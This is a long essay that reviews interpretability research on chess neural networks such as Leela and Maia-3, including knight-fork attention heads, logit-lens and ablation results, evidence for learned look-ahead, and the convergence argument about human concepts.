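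The effect of the g2 pawn is surprising because the pawn plays no part in the mate. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network overvalues defence because the pawn protects White's queen and king. They tested parts of this explanation by changing a feature for queen exchanges and one for enemy checks. These changes moved the probabilities of the relevant moves by only 2 to 4 percentage points, compared with 62 for removing the pawn feature. Most of the pawn feature's effect remains unexplained.

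### What a feature's name can hide

In another position, BT4 correctly preferred a knight sacrifice. Lin and colleagues suggest that it did so partly because the move helps open the d-file for a rook. They based this on their interpretation of the features that affected the move and did not test an open-file feature.

The feature they associate with half-open files passed a test, but the rule tested whether an enemy rook or queen could reach the square within two moves to give check, with at most two pieces in the way. It didn't check for pawns, so the 98.3% precision is evidence that the feature detects a threat of check, but not that it detects half-open files.

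The rule used to test a feature can also be narrower than the feature's name. Lin and colleagues tested the feature for a rook or queen lost to a check by looking for skewers, where a piece attacks the king and wins whatever stands behind it. A knight fork can also win a rook with check, as in the worked example, but the rule would count an activation on that fork as an error. Some of the 28.5% of activations that failed the test might therefore be forks.

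Karvonen and colleagues named one feature "knight on e2 or e7" based on its strongest activations, then suggested that it might detect an opponent's knight on the e-file, one square from the opponent's back rank. That description covers both squares because the network represents pieces relative to the side to move.

The strongest activations are especially likely to mislead people about forks. Suppose a feature counts how many valuable enemy pieces a knight attacks, and that 2% of positions have one such attack and 0.1% have two. The top examples would all be forks, but about 95% of the positions where the feature is active would contain only a single attack. Coverage wouldn't reveal this either, because a threshold at half the maximum would separate forks from single attacks perfectly, giving an F1 score of 1. The later layers would still receive the weaker activations, so in most cases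 the network would be using the feature as a threat detector. Sampling examples from the whole range of activations would expose the mistake, but causal tests would be needed to show whether networks really build forks from simpler threats.

People may overlook mobility when they examine features one at a time. Leela's knight and bishop features mark the squares those pieces can reach, so adding up their activations could give an approximate count of available moves. None of the 21 features that Lin and colleagues tested against rules represents this total. Such a feature could still exist, since the paper describes only a tiny fraction of the nearly half a million features. BT4 also has features that are active on every square when its predicted value is high or low.

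A researcher could measure how widely a concept is spread across features by predicting it from the best feature alone, then the best ten, then the best hundred. If one feature did almost as well as a hundred, the concept would have its own feature. The researcher should repeat this with dictionaries of several sizes, because a larger dictionary may split the same concept across more features. For mobility, the test positions should also have equal material, or a feature that only detects extra pieces could be mistaken for one that tracks the number of available moves.

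## Testing whether an attention head detects knight forks

Monroe and colleagues found features for forks in Maia-3 but didn't test how the network comes to play one. In the summer of 2026, David Litman traced the network's knight forks to a single attention head, but his later tests contradicted his first description of what the head does. He reported this in three posts on the forum LessWrong, followed in September by a paper, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026).

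Litman designed and ran the experiments alone, without outside funding, though the paper gives his affiliation as a laboratory at the Salk Institute. The posts study the smallest published version of Maia-3, which has 5 million parameters. According to its model card, *Maia3-5M*, it has the same task of predicting human moves, so a fork detector in it wouldn't count as rediscovery. The question is how much evidence it takes to call a component a fork detector.

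### The logit lens

Maia-3 has eight layers, which Litman numbers from 0 to 7. In each layer, the attention heads and then the MLP add their results to a running list of numbers for each square. After the last layer, the network gives every move a raw score, called a logit:

logit(i → j) = q_i · k_j / √d

This is the dot-product formula from attention, with q_i taken from the final list for the starting square i and k_j from the final list for the destination j. As in attention, exponentiating turns the scores, or logits, into proportions, which here are the moves' probabilities. Adding 1 to a move's logit therefore multiplies its probability relative to the other moves by about 2.7.

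The logit lens applies this last step early, computing the logits from the lists partway through the network and skipping the remaining layers. Litman did this at 18 points: at the start, after the attention heads and after the MLP in each layer, and at the end. The resulting curve shows how a move's logit changes through the network.

The method needs some adjustment for Leela, whose layers rescale the running lists after every addition. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, set the later layers' contributions to zero but kept the rescaling. The moves they read from successive layers got better and better, which suggests that the lens was measuring something real. But in many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the correct move and the final output did not, so a high logit in the middle of the network doesn't mean that the network will play the move.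 Information about a move may also be present in a form that the last step can't decode, so a low logit doesn't show that the network has failed to detect the move.

### Removing one threat at a time

Litman collected 500 royal forks by knights from Lichess games. In each, the knight captured nothing and no enemy piece could take it on its new square. He set the players' rating to 2700 and recorded the first point at which the fork's logit passed 2.5, a threshold he admits is somewhat arbitrary.

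In about 92% of the positions, the fork appeared in the network's activations just after the attention heads of layer 5. This makes sense because attention, unlike an MLP, can combine information from the squares of the knight, the king and the queen.

This is Litman's main example, with Black to move:

```
8  . . . . . . k .
7  . p q . . p p p
6  p . . . . . . .
5  . . . p . . . .
4  . P . N n . . .
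3  P . . Q P P . .
2  . B . . . . P b
1  . . . . . . . K
   a b c d e f g h
```

Black's knight goes from e4 to f2, where it attacks the king on h1 and the queen on d3.

A fork of king and queen is usually the best move, so layer 5 might be where the network selects its best move. It might also be where the network processes knight moves of any kind. To test the first possibility, Litman tracked the second-best move in each position. To test the second, he kept the knight move the same but removed the queen or moved the king to a square where the knight wouldn't attack it.

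| Move | First readable after layer 5's attention |
| --- | --- |
| Knight attacks king and queen | About 92% |
| Knight gives check only | About 70% |
| Knight attacks queen only | 32% |
| Knight attacks neither | 6% |
| Second-best move in the position | About 18% |

The check accounts for most of the effect. Without the queen, the knight's move was the network's first choice in only 172 of the 500 positions, or 34%, but it still became readable at layer 5 in about twice as many. Litman concluded that the layer probably handles forcing moves, which the opponent must answer immediately, and that forks are the clearest case.

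Some of the check-only moves are still very strong. In the example, knight to f2 is checkmate, because Black's bishop covers g1 and Black's queen protects the bishop. Removing White's queen takes away the fork without making the move worse.

The percentages count only moves whose logits rise past 2.5, so they don't distinguish a move that never reaches that threshold from one that reaches it in another layer. The 6% figure therefore doesn't rule out that layer 5 affects harmless knight moves. A head could be lowering their logits, and this test wouldn't detect it.

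### Do the two threats add up?

A network could have a separate feature for royal forks, or it could give a move some credit for the check and some for attacking the queen. To tell these apart, Litman compared the logits of the same knight move on the four versions of the board:

I = fork − check only − queen attack only + neither

The last term is there because a knight move has some logit even when it threatens nothing. Call that b, and suppose a check adds c and an attack on the queen adds q. If the fork's logit is b + c + q, then

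I = (b + c + q) − (b + c) − (b + q) + b = 0

A positive I means that the fork scores higher than its two threats can explain.

Litman expected a positive value because a royal fork is rare but important, so it seems worth a feature of its own. Instead, the value stayed close to zero through most of the network, then rose to about 1.5 near the end. He describes the representation as mostly compositional, meaning the network builds it from the separate threats, and says the late rise may or may not be significant.

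The late rise deserves more weight than that, because the last layers are closest to the logits that determine the move. An extra 1.5 there multiplies the fork's probability, relative to the other moves, by about 4.5. In the early layers, the value of I would be near zero whatever the network was doing, because the network has not yet computed either threat. The average could also hide a large positive value in some positions and a negative one in others.

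Even an I of exactly zero wouldn't mean that the network treats a fork as merely two threats. Here is an invented example, in which each logit is relative to all the other moves combined:

| Knight attacks | Logit | Probability of the move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | −6 | 0.2% |
| King only | −3 | 4.7% |
| Queen only | −3 | 4.7% |
| Both | 0 | 50% |

The logits are exactly additive, but the network is about ten times as likely to play the fork as a move with one threat. The final exponential has much the same effect as the constant of −2 in the fork neuron described earlier, which kept the neuron inactive until every condition was met. A network can therefore play forks as a chess player would, even if it has no feature for them.

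### Removing head 5

The 5-million-parameter network has eight attention heads in each layer. Litman noticed that head 5 in layer 5 had a knight-shaped pattern, which by itself shows only that the head connects squares a knight's move apart.

In the example position, his published scores imply that in this head, f2, where the knight lands, gives about three times as much attention to the king's square as to the queen's. A head adds up the information it takes from different squares, so it could pass on a check and an attack on the queen as two separate amounts. This would fit the additive result, although the attention weights must sum to 1, so more attention to the king leaves less for the queen.

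To test whether the network depends on the head, Litman subtracted the head's contribution from the running lists and ran the rest of the network as normal. He did this for 100 forks, then repeated it for the other heads in the layer.

| Head removed from layer 5 | Average change in the fork's logit | Forks no longer the first choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head 5 | −2.94 | 62 of 100 |
| Any other head | At most 0.14 lost | At most 11 of 100 |

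Lowering the fork's logit by 2.94 makes the fork about 19 times less likely relative to the other moves, provided their logits stay the same. If the ablation had lowered every move's logit equally, the probabilities wouldn't have changed. But in 62 positions another move overtook the fork, which shows that the fork's logit fell relative to that move's.

The loss varied a good deal between positions, with a standard deviation of 1.27. Litman reports a similar average loss, 2.78, in the announcement of chessformer_lens, his software library for such experiments. When he removed each head in the network one at a time, on 300 forks, removing head 5 of layer 5 again had by far the largest effect.

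This is good evidence that the network relies on head 5 to play these forks, but it isn't evidence that the head detects forks. Every move in the experiment was a knight move, so a head that carried information about all knight moves would have given the same result. Litman raised this problem at the end of his second post. The announcement of his library still offers a demonstration that traces knight forks to a single head. That description is true of the ablation, but readers could easily take it as a claim about the head's function.

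### Knight moves that fork nothing

Litman next tested forks by pawns. A pawn that attacks a king and queen together makes the same double threat as a knight, so if head 5 detected forks in general, removing it should make the network less likely to play the pawn fork. Across 250 pawn forks, removing head 5 changed the logit by an average of only +0.10.

Each figure is the move's logit without the head minus its logit with the head, so a negative figure means the head raised the logit and a positive one means it lowered it. The head therefore slightly lowered the logits of pawn forks, if it affected them at all.

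That rules out a general fork detector, but a detector of knight forks alone would also ignore pawns. The stronger evidence against the original label comes from knight moves that don't fork anything. Litman left out captures, checks and blunders, then sorted the remaining moves into four groups by whether they were good or bad and whether they were attacking or quiet. Good moves were the network's first choice, while bad moves had a probability of at most 2% and ranked around tenth or lower. Attacking moves created a new attack on a piece that was undefended or worth more than a knight, and quiet moves created no new attack.

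| Knight move | Quiet | Attacking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good | −0.30 | −0.67 |
| Bad | +0.78 | +0.27 |

A detector of knight forks should have had no effect on any of the four groups. This head raised good knight moves and lowered bad ones, and in both rows its effect was more favourable for attacking moves than for quiet ones. Litman now calls it a "knight move auditor", a head that grades knight moves. On this reading, royal forks stood out because they are among the best moves a knight can make.

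The gap between the rows may be partly an effect of how he chose the moves. The labels "good" and "bad" come from the network's own probabilities, which head 5 helps to set. Suppose the head added a random amount to every knight move. The network's first choices would tend to be moves the head had raised, and those near the bottom would tend to be moves it had lowered. Removing the head would then give negative figures in the top row and positive ones in the bottom row, even though its effect was unrelated to move quality. Using Stockfish to label the moves would avoid this problem.

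The difference between the columns is harder to explain away, because Litman selected the quiet and attacking moves in each row by the same standard of quality. The value for attacking moves is 0.37 lower among good moves and 0.51 lower among bad ones. Given his standard errors of 0.03 to 0.07, those two differences could easily be equal.

This bears on Litman's further claim that the head's most distinctive function is to suppress pointless moves, those that are both bad and quiet. The figure of +0.78 is the largest in the table, but adding a penalty for bad moves to a penalty for quiet moves would give roughly the same result, so the head needn't have a special response to pointless moves. Its effect on a single royal fork is also more than three times as large as its effect on a single pointless move, though a typical position has more pointless knight moves than forks.

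Litman also tested hollow attacks, his term for knight moves that attack something without creating a serious threat. He used 400 moves for each type of target.

| Target of the hollow attack | Change when head 5 is removed |
| --- | --- |
| Queen | +0.56 |
| Rook | +0.13 |
| Bishop | −0.01 |
| Pawn | −0.11 |

The head had lowered the logits of ineffective attacks on queens the most. In one position where a knight attacked the queen effectively, removing the head lowered the move's logit by 1.13, so the head doesn't simply raise or lower the logits of all attacks on queens. But a single position is a weak comparison for an average over 400 positions.

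The definitions also overlap. A queen is always worth more than a knight, so any new attack on a queen would have counted as a real attack in the four-group test. Attacking a queen usually gains at least some time, so the hollow cases may be unusual in other ways, for example because the knight is badly placed afterwards.

Ablation also doesn't show where the grading happens. The five layers before layer 5 may already work out which squares are good for a knight, with head 5 only passing the result along. Removing the head would do the same damage whether it grades the squares itself or only passes the grades along. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter could leave the head in place and replace what it receives from particular squares, such as the queen's, with what it receives in a position where the queen isn't under attack.

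### The same forks at different ratings

For the September paper, Litman moved to the 23-million-parameter version of Maia-3 and asked how its handling of forks changes with the rating it is given, while its weights stay fixed. Monroe and colleagues explain that the network represents a rating as a blend of two learned lists of numbers, one for a rating of 0 and one for a rating of 5000. The 5000 list makes up 14% of the blend at a rating of 700 and half at 2500.

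Litman collected 500 royal forks for each of four pieces: pawns, bishops, knights and rooks. He removed each of the network's 128 heads in turn, at every hundredth rating point from 700 to 2500, and measured how much the fork's logit changed. He then calculated the average depth of the heads that mattered:

centre of mass = Σ (layer × size of change) / Σ (size of change)

Both sums include all the heads and use the absolute value of each change. For example, if heads in layers 2 and 5 each change the logit by 1, the centre of mass is 3.5. If the change from layer 5 grows to 3, the centre of mass rises to 4.25, even though the change from layer 2 is still 1.

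The centre of mass moved deeper at every one of the 18 steps in rating, for all four pieces. These figures cover the positions where the fork was the network's first choice at every rating:

| Forking piece | Positions | Shift from 700 to 2500, in layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knight | 368 | +0.88 |
| Bishop | 243 | +0.55 |
| Rook | 238 | +0.52 |
| Pawn | 261 | +0.52 |

More than half of the knight's shift to later layers had already happened by a rating of 1100. Litman had predicted that tactics would instead become readable in earlier layers as the rating rose. A second measure, based on the logit lens, was consistent with the ablations, since the fork's logit passed 75% of its final value later in the network at higher ratings.

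As in the small example above, the shift comes mostly from deeper heads adding to what was already there. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount at every rating, for every piece. Two others, in layers 5 and 7, became four to eight times as important for knight forks and accounted for 30% of the total effect at 2500. The one in layer 5 also attends in a knight's pattern, much like head 5 in the smaller network. But the two networks were trained separately, so the resemblance doesn't establish that the heads do the same job. The larger network also seems to use more heads for the task, so removing one might do less damage. Other researchers had already found heads in Leela that specialise by piece.

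Much of the deepening is unrelated to forks. In the same positions, the network's best alternative to the knight fork shifted about 0.3 layers deeper, and so did blunders that left a piece undefended. Both kinds of move became less likely as the rating rose, so the shift doesn't just reflect growing confidence in a move. Across all 500 knight forks, subtracting the alternative's shift leaves about 0.51 layers for the fork itself.

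Litman compares the deepening to a finding that human players plan further ahead as they gain expertise. The comparison is loose, because a later layer isn't the same as a later move. His results on puzzles also count against it. After he subtracted the shift of the best other move, the solutions to checkmates in one, two and three moves shifted by similar amounts. Of the 13 puzzle types he tested, smothered mates, in which a knight gives checkmate, had the largest shift. That suggests the piece matters more than the length of the calculation.

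### Whether a fork exceeds its parts

The paper returns to the question of whether a fork is more than two threats. Litman again edited the boards to leave only one threat, and measured how far the centre of mass shifted between ratings of 700 and 2500. For knights, the fork's shift was larger than the other two combined, which he takes as consistent with a fork feature that exceeds the sum of its parts. His figures for bishops and rooks allow the same comparison:

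| Piece | Fork | Check only | Queen attack only | Sum of the two parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knight | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Bishop | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Rook | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.63 |

The rook shows the opposite pattern. However, the sum of the parts counts the general deepening twice, while the fork includes it once. The earlier formula corrected for this by adding back the "neither" case, which the paper doesn't report. If we use the shift of the best alternative move in its place, the fork exceeds its parts by about 0.41 layers for knights, 0.30 for bishops and 0.15 for rooks.

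This still wouldn't contradict the additive result in the smaller network, because centres of mass don't add up the way logits do. Suppose that at a low rating a knight move depends only on a head in layer 2, with an effect of 1, and that at a high rating each threat adds an effect of 1 in layer 5. The centre of mass then shifts from layer 2 to 3.5 for a move with one threat, and to 4 for a fork. Two single-threat shifts add up to 3 layers, but the fork's shift is only 2, even though the threats contribute additively to the logit. A fork's shift can therefore differ from the sum of its parts whether or not the network has a fork feature.

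The two results also come from different networks, and the first used a single rating. A direct comparison would require calculating I from the final logits of the 23-million-parameter network at each rating, using the paper's edited boards plus a "neither" version of each. If the late rise of 1.5 in the smaller network reflects a real fork feature, the larger network should also have a positive I, and removing the deeper heads one at a time would show which of them it depends on.

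## Recognised patterns or calculated moves

A network can favour a fork for two reasons. It may have learned that the pattern usually wins, so it gives a higher score to any knight move that attacks a king and a rook together. Or it may represent the moves that follow, in which the king moves away and the knight takes the rook, and favour the fork because of that capture. Choosing a move this way, using future moves that the network itself represents, is called look-ahead.

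Both explanations predict that the network will play a fork that works. Their predictions can differ when the pattern of a fork is present but the tactic fails. In both of these variations on the worked example, White's knight can move from d5 to c7 and attack the king and rook.

```
   The fork fails              The fork works

8  r . . . k . . .          8  r . . . k . . .
7  p p . . . p p p          7  p p . . . p p p
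6  . . . . n . . .          6  . . . . n . . .
5  . . . N . . . .          5  . . . N . . . .
4  . . . . . . . .          4  . . . . . . . .
3  . . . . . . . .          3  . . . . . . . .
2  P . . . . P P P          2  P . . . . P P P
1  . . . R . . K .          1  . . . . R . K .
   a b c d e f g h             a b c d e f g h
```

On the left, Black's knight takes White's. On the right, White's rook pins Black's knight to the king, so the knight can't take anything and Black loses the rook on a8.

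| Position | Shape alone | Shape, unless an enemy piece attacks c7 | Look-ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | Plays the fork | Plays the fork | Plays the fork |
| Left | Plays the fork | Rejects it | Rejects it |
| Right | Plays the fork | Rejects it | Plays the fork |

The rule in the third column is one of many possibilities between the two extremes. An exception for pinned defenders would correct its mistake on the right, and more exceptions would correct others. With enough exceptions, a set of patterns would give the same result as look-ahead in almost every position the network is likely to evaluate. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of future moves inside the network.

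### Puzzles that a small network can't solve

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, give the knight fork as an example of a move that a network might choose from geometry alone. They looked for look-ahead in a Leela transformer run without search, which has 15 layers with 24 attention heads each.

They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line. They count half-moves, so the "third move" is the player's second. To find puzzles that simple patterns wouldn't solve, they used a much smaller Leela network with 390,000 parameters, against 109 million in the main one. A puzzle stayed in the set if it met three conditions:

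- The small network gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10%.
- The large network gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, which suggests that the reply was fairly obvious.

About 22,500 puzzles remained after filtering. In the main example, White's knight goes to g6, a pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The filter would have removed any fork that the small network could find, so the results apply to difficult tactics rather than typical positions.

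### Activation patching

Jenner and colleagues used activation patching to find out which squares carry the information the network uses to choose a move. They made a "corrupted" copy of each position by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose changes that cut the large network's probability for the correct move to below 10% but barely affected the small network. They then ran the large network on the original position, replaced the activations for one square at one layer with those from the corrupted position, and let the remaining layers run as normal.

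The effect of a patch is how far it lowers the correct move's log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. The log odds should fall if the network needed information on that square that differs between the two positions.

Patching had the largest effect at the edited square in early layers, at the third move's destination in middle layers, and at the first move's destination in late layers. Patching the third move's destination at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any of the other squares averaged 0.55.

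This test would be less informative for a fork. In the mating example, h4 is empty until the rook arrives, so a simple pattern is less likely to depend on it. In the fork on c7, the third move captures a rook that is already on a8. Recognising the fork as a pattern depends on that rook as much as look-ahead does, so patching a8 would damage either one. A better test would change something that matters only after the capture, such as whether the knight can get out of the corner.

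### Heads that connect future moves to present ones

When Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger effect than the others. It often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's, which they describe as moving information "backward in time". They set only this connection to zero, out of the head's 4,096 connections between squares. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds fell by over 1.5, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Removing all the other connections at once had much less effect.

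They also inspected attention patterns by eye and found that, of 360 heads, 22 follow knight moves, 27 follow bishop moves and 29 follow rook moves. To test whether these heads compute the consequences of a future move, they cut the connections leading out of the third move's destination, but only in the heads for the piece that would land there. They left the connection to that piece's current square intact so the network could still represent the move. In 60% of the puzzles they tested, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Cutting the same connections in heads for other pieces, or cutting connections from a random square, had little effect.

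That control makes this the strongest of their results. If the third move is a rook move to h4, the network depends on what a rook could do from h4 before the rook gets there.

Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move would land, given the first move's destination t:

P(y) ∝ exp((U h_y) · (V h_t) + c)

Here h_y and h_t are the activations on squares y and t, and U, V and c are learned in training. The formula compares two squares as an attention head does. After layer 12, the probe identified the right square 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. As with AlphaZero, this control rules out the possibility that the probe computes the answer entirely by itself, but it doesn't show that the trained network reached the answer by calculating moves.

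Most of this evidence comes from sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the full collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece that moved there. Where the two squares differ, Jenner and colleagues found weaker effects throughout, and the special connection in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other connections combined. Forks that give check usually fall into this second group, because the king moves to a different square.

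### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied the same network and sorted the puzzles by where the moves land. Each new destination square gets the next number, and a repeated square keeps its number. The sacrifice on g6 is 112, because the pawn captures the knight on g6 and the rook then moves to a different square. The fork in the worked example is 123, because the knight moves to c7, the king to e7 or f8, and the knight then to a8.

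L12H12 was the most important head for 112 puzzles, but no single head had a strong effect on 123 puzzles. The network may still look ahead in forks using several heads, or it may recognise them in some other way. Cruz doesn't report forks separately.

The study also extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's destination had a clear effect in most types of five-move puzzle. For the seventh move, the probe's accuracy was low but above that for a random network, so the evidence for the headline claim that the network looks seven moves ahead is weak.

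The pattern of squares seems to matter more than how far ahead the moves are. Head L12H12 responds when two successive moves land on the same square and the next lands elsewhere, whether those are moves 1 to 3 or 3 to 5. A mechanism that works at several depths looks less like a memorised tactic than one that works at only one depth. But L12H12 responds more strongly in lines that end in checkmate, while L12H17 responds more in lines that don't, so the mechanism isn't fully general.

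Cruz also collected 609 puzzles with two good lines, where the network gave each line's first move a probability of around one half. Patching the third move's destination square in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as one would expect if it were comparing continuations. Lin and colleagues likewise report signs that Leela processes several lines in parallel.

### How the choice of move changes with depth

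Sandmann and colleagues first published *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* in 2025 as a shorter paper, *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They used the logit lens to read a choice of move from the input and from each of the 15 layers (numbered 0 to 14) of the same Leela network, then entered each layer as a separate player in a tournament.

| Move read from | Elo |
| --- | --- |
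| Input | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Full network | 2,268 |

The middle layers add little, and most of the later improvement starts at layer 12, which contains L12H12. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that this is where the results of look-ahead reach the squares from which the network reads its move. The timing fits that explanation, but any other useful computation would produce the same pattern if it finished late or if the lens couldn't decode it earlier.

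One of their solved puzzles is a knight fork combined with a discovered attack. The knight's move to d6 competes with a queen capture on a5:

| Move read from | Knight to d6 | Queen takes on a5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | 32.1% | 0.2% |
| Layer 2 | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| Layer 6 | 0.5% | 58.3% |
| Layer 12 | 1.7% | 56.5% |
| Layer 13 | 24.4% | 46.2% |
| Full network | 65.3% | 12.2% |

The 32.1% at the input can't reflect early recognition of the fork. No information has moved between squares at that point, so the lens can combine only what is stored for the knight's square and for d6, and neither includes the positions of Black's pieces elsewhere. Another knight check scored higher, at 36.0%. The fork stays below 3% from layer 3 to layer 12 and becomes the first choice only in the final layer. A fast fork detector in the early layers would have produced a different curve, unless later layers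 had to confirm the fork before it affected the choice of move.

### Solutions that the network finds and drops

Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which an intermediate layer's preferred move is correct but the network's final choice is not. In all of them, the network plays the rest of the solution correctly once someone has made the first move for it.

With 15 layers, some intermediate choices will be right by luck, so they repeated Jenner's tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's destination had an unusually large effect in 86% of the puzzles suitable for the test. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

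They then took 2,068 of these puzzles in which the correct move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer, and cut the single L12H12 connection from the third move's destination to the first's. The correct move dropped from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with only 9.8% when they cut all the head's other connections instead. So in at least a sizeable minority of these puzzles, the network had found the move partly through look-ahead and then discarded it. The true share may be higher, because the information can take other routes.

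In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the discarded solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safety, which usually helps but is wrong in these positions.

The training objective doesn't seem to be the problem. When run on the same puzzles, the search that generates Leela's training targets gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. If these positions had appeared in training, the network would have learned to play the solution.

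### What each layer's moves favour

To test the safety explanation, Sandmann and colleagues measured how each layer's preferred moves change the terms of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation:

preference of layer ℓ for concept c = Σ over legal moves m of π_ℓ(m) × (c after m − c before m)

Here π_ℓ(m) is the probability that layer ℓ gives to move m. Suppose a rook move raises the mobility score by 40 and a retreat lowers it by 10. A layer that gives the rook move 60% and the retreat 40% has a preference for mobility of 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 10 = 20. A layer with the probabilities reversed has a preference of 10.

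They computed this for 93 versions of Stockfish's terms on 10,000 positions from computer games. Preferences for most terms fluctuate up to layer 5, stay fairly steady from layer 6 to layer 10, then rise or fall smoothly. After layer 10, the network increasingly favours moves that make its own king safer and reduce the opponent's threats, while its preference for creating threats and exposing the enemy king declines.

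Mobility and rook placement are among the plotted terms, but the paper discusses neither separately, saying only that most terms follow the three phases and some do not. Open files are only part of the rooks term, so even a clear rise in that term wouldn't show that late layers favour open files.

The measure also doesn't show why a move was chosen. In the small example, the first layer might favour the rook move because it threatens mate, with extra mobility as a side effect. Better players leave fewer pieces exposed, so a fall in the opponent's threats could partly reflect stronger play.

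There is also causal evidence for threats. Sandmann and colleagues calculated the direction in the activations that most increases the final preference for each concept, then shifted the activations along or against it. Reducing the influence of the opponent's threats at layer 13 raised the network's success on ordinary puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%. The same change recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that had not been used to choose it. Shifts in random directions helped far less.

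However, the change also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it does more than restore lost solutions. It probably makes forcing moves more attractive in general, which would help in puzzles because the answer is so often a forcing move. The paper checked whether the concepts merely stand in for captures, checks and sacrifices. That explanation accounted for part of the effect, but three of the four safety-related concepts worked better than it predicted. The case for a late preference against risky moves is therefore fairly good, though Stockfish's terms may not describe that preference exactly.

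### Could it be a long pattern?

Someone could accept all of this evidence and still deny that the network calculates. In the mating example, it might have learned that a knight check on g6 tends to work when the king is in the corner and a rook can reach the h-file, along with exceptions such as an enemy bishop that can block the mate or an enemy knight that guards h4. This multi-move pattern also requires information about h4, so patching that square would hurt the network and a probe could find the rook's destination there, even if the network never worked through the moves.

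On this view, the important question is whether the method generalises. Real look-ahead would follow the predicted moves and judge the result, even for a combination unlike any in the training data, whereas a learned pattern would fail if training had never included the relevant exception.

Jenner replies that there is no sharp boundary between recognising patterns and calculating moves. A network could memorise one mate on particular squares, or also handle its mirror image, or all rook mates along a file, or both mates and trapped queens. Further steps like these lead gradually from narrow patterns to a general algorithm. He places Leela somewhere in the middle and points to its attention heads as mechanisms it uses in many kinds of position.

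The objection is right that patching and probing can't settle whether the network calculates moves or recognises patterns, and Cruz concedes that the results could reflect sophisticated pattern matching. But the shared heads are evidence against the network relying on a large collection of unrelated patterns. If each tactic had its own detector, there would be no reason for one connection in one head to matter in thousands of different puzzles, or for the rook heads to matter specifically when the future move is a rook move. It is still uncertain how far the shared mechanism extends to new combinations.

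One proposed test removes a tactical motif from the data used to train a network to predict forced mates, but keeps it in the data used to train it to choose moves. A network that looks ahead should still predict the mate, because it can follow its own moves to the end. Jenner expects the network to succeed on a narrow motif but is less sure about a broad one. He adds that success would be more likely if the mate and move outputs shared most of the network, which makes a positive result harder to interpret.

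The pinned defender in the right-hand diagram suggests a version of this test for forks. An experimenter could leave out of the training data every fork in which a pinned piece appears to guard the forking square, but keep ordinary forks and ordinary pins. If the network played the excluded forks correctly, it would be combining what it had learned about forks and pins. If it also rejected the fork on the left, that would rule out the shape-only rule.

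### Reading a fork or mobility signal

A probe or sparse feature that detects forks could therefore be detecting the shape, the capture that follows, or a conclusion that the fork works. Positions like those in the two diagrams help distinguish these possibilities. If the signal is equally strong in both, it probably represents the shape, which the network may use as a starting point for look-ahead. If it is strong only in the right-hand diagram, it already takes the reply into account and is not a static fork rule.

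Networks may differ in whether they recognise a fork as a static pattern or calculate the moves that follow. Stockfish's small network seemed to detect a fork without search. It has only a few layers in which to work through successive moves, so a static pattern is a more plausible explanation for it than for Leela.

Mobility signals can be ambiguous too. Leela's rook heads connect squares that are a rook's move apart, and the network uses them to assess a rook that hasn't moved yet. A feature for "squares a rook can reach" might therefore describe the rook's mobility now or after a future move. To separate the two, an experimenter could use Jenner's method to cut the rook heads' connections from the rook's current square in one run and from its future square in another, then compare the effects on the score.

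Look-ahead could make a network's score rise with mobility even if the network has no rule that rewards mobility. Search had this effect in Smith's program with random square weights, and a network that evaluates several continuations internally might favour mobile pieces for the same reason.

The forgotten puzzles complicate tests that judge a signal by the moves the network plays. If the network makes a quiet move when a fork is available, its fork detector may still be working, and later layers may have favoured a safer move. Reading the choice of move at earlier layers would help to distinguish this from a failure to detect the fork.

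## What a match with human concepts allows an interpreter to conclude

If a network represents mobility without being taught it, an interpreter might conclude that other networks will share the concept, that the concept explains the network's moves, or that whatever human concepts leave out deserves the most attention. The evidence supports some of these conclusions better than others.

### The convergence argument

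1. AlphaZero learned chess without human games or human labels.
2. After training, simple probes can read human concepts such as mobility from its network.
3. Human influence can't explain this, so the concepts probably reflect the structure of chess.
4. Other tasks have structure too, so other capable networks probably share some concepts with people.

McGrath and colleagues chose AlphaZero with this argument in mind. Researchers had already found human concepts in image classifiers and language models, but those networks had learned from human data and none of them outperformed people. AlphaZero had learned without human data and did outperform people. McGrath and colleagues wrote in their preprint that if its network contained human concepts, "it is likely we will find them elsewhere". In the journal version, they wrote more cautiously that the result "broadens the range of systems" in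 which to expect such concepts.

Mini (2022), in *Natural abstractions and AlphaZero*, connects the result to the natural abstractions hypothesis, the idea that very different learners will arrive at many of the same high-level concepts because the structure of the world favours them. Mini points out that the piece values fitted to AlphaZero's output came close to the textbook ones, but adds in a footnote that this isn't very surprising, because chess is something of a toy example.

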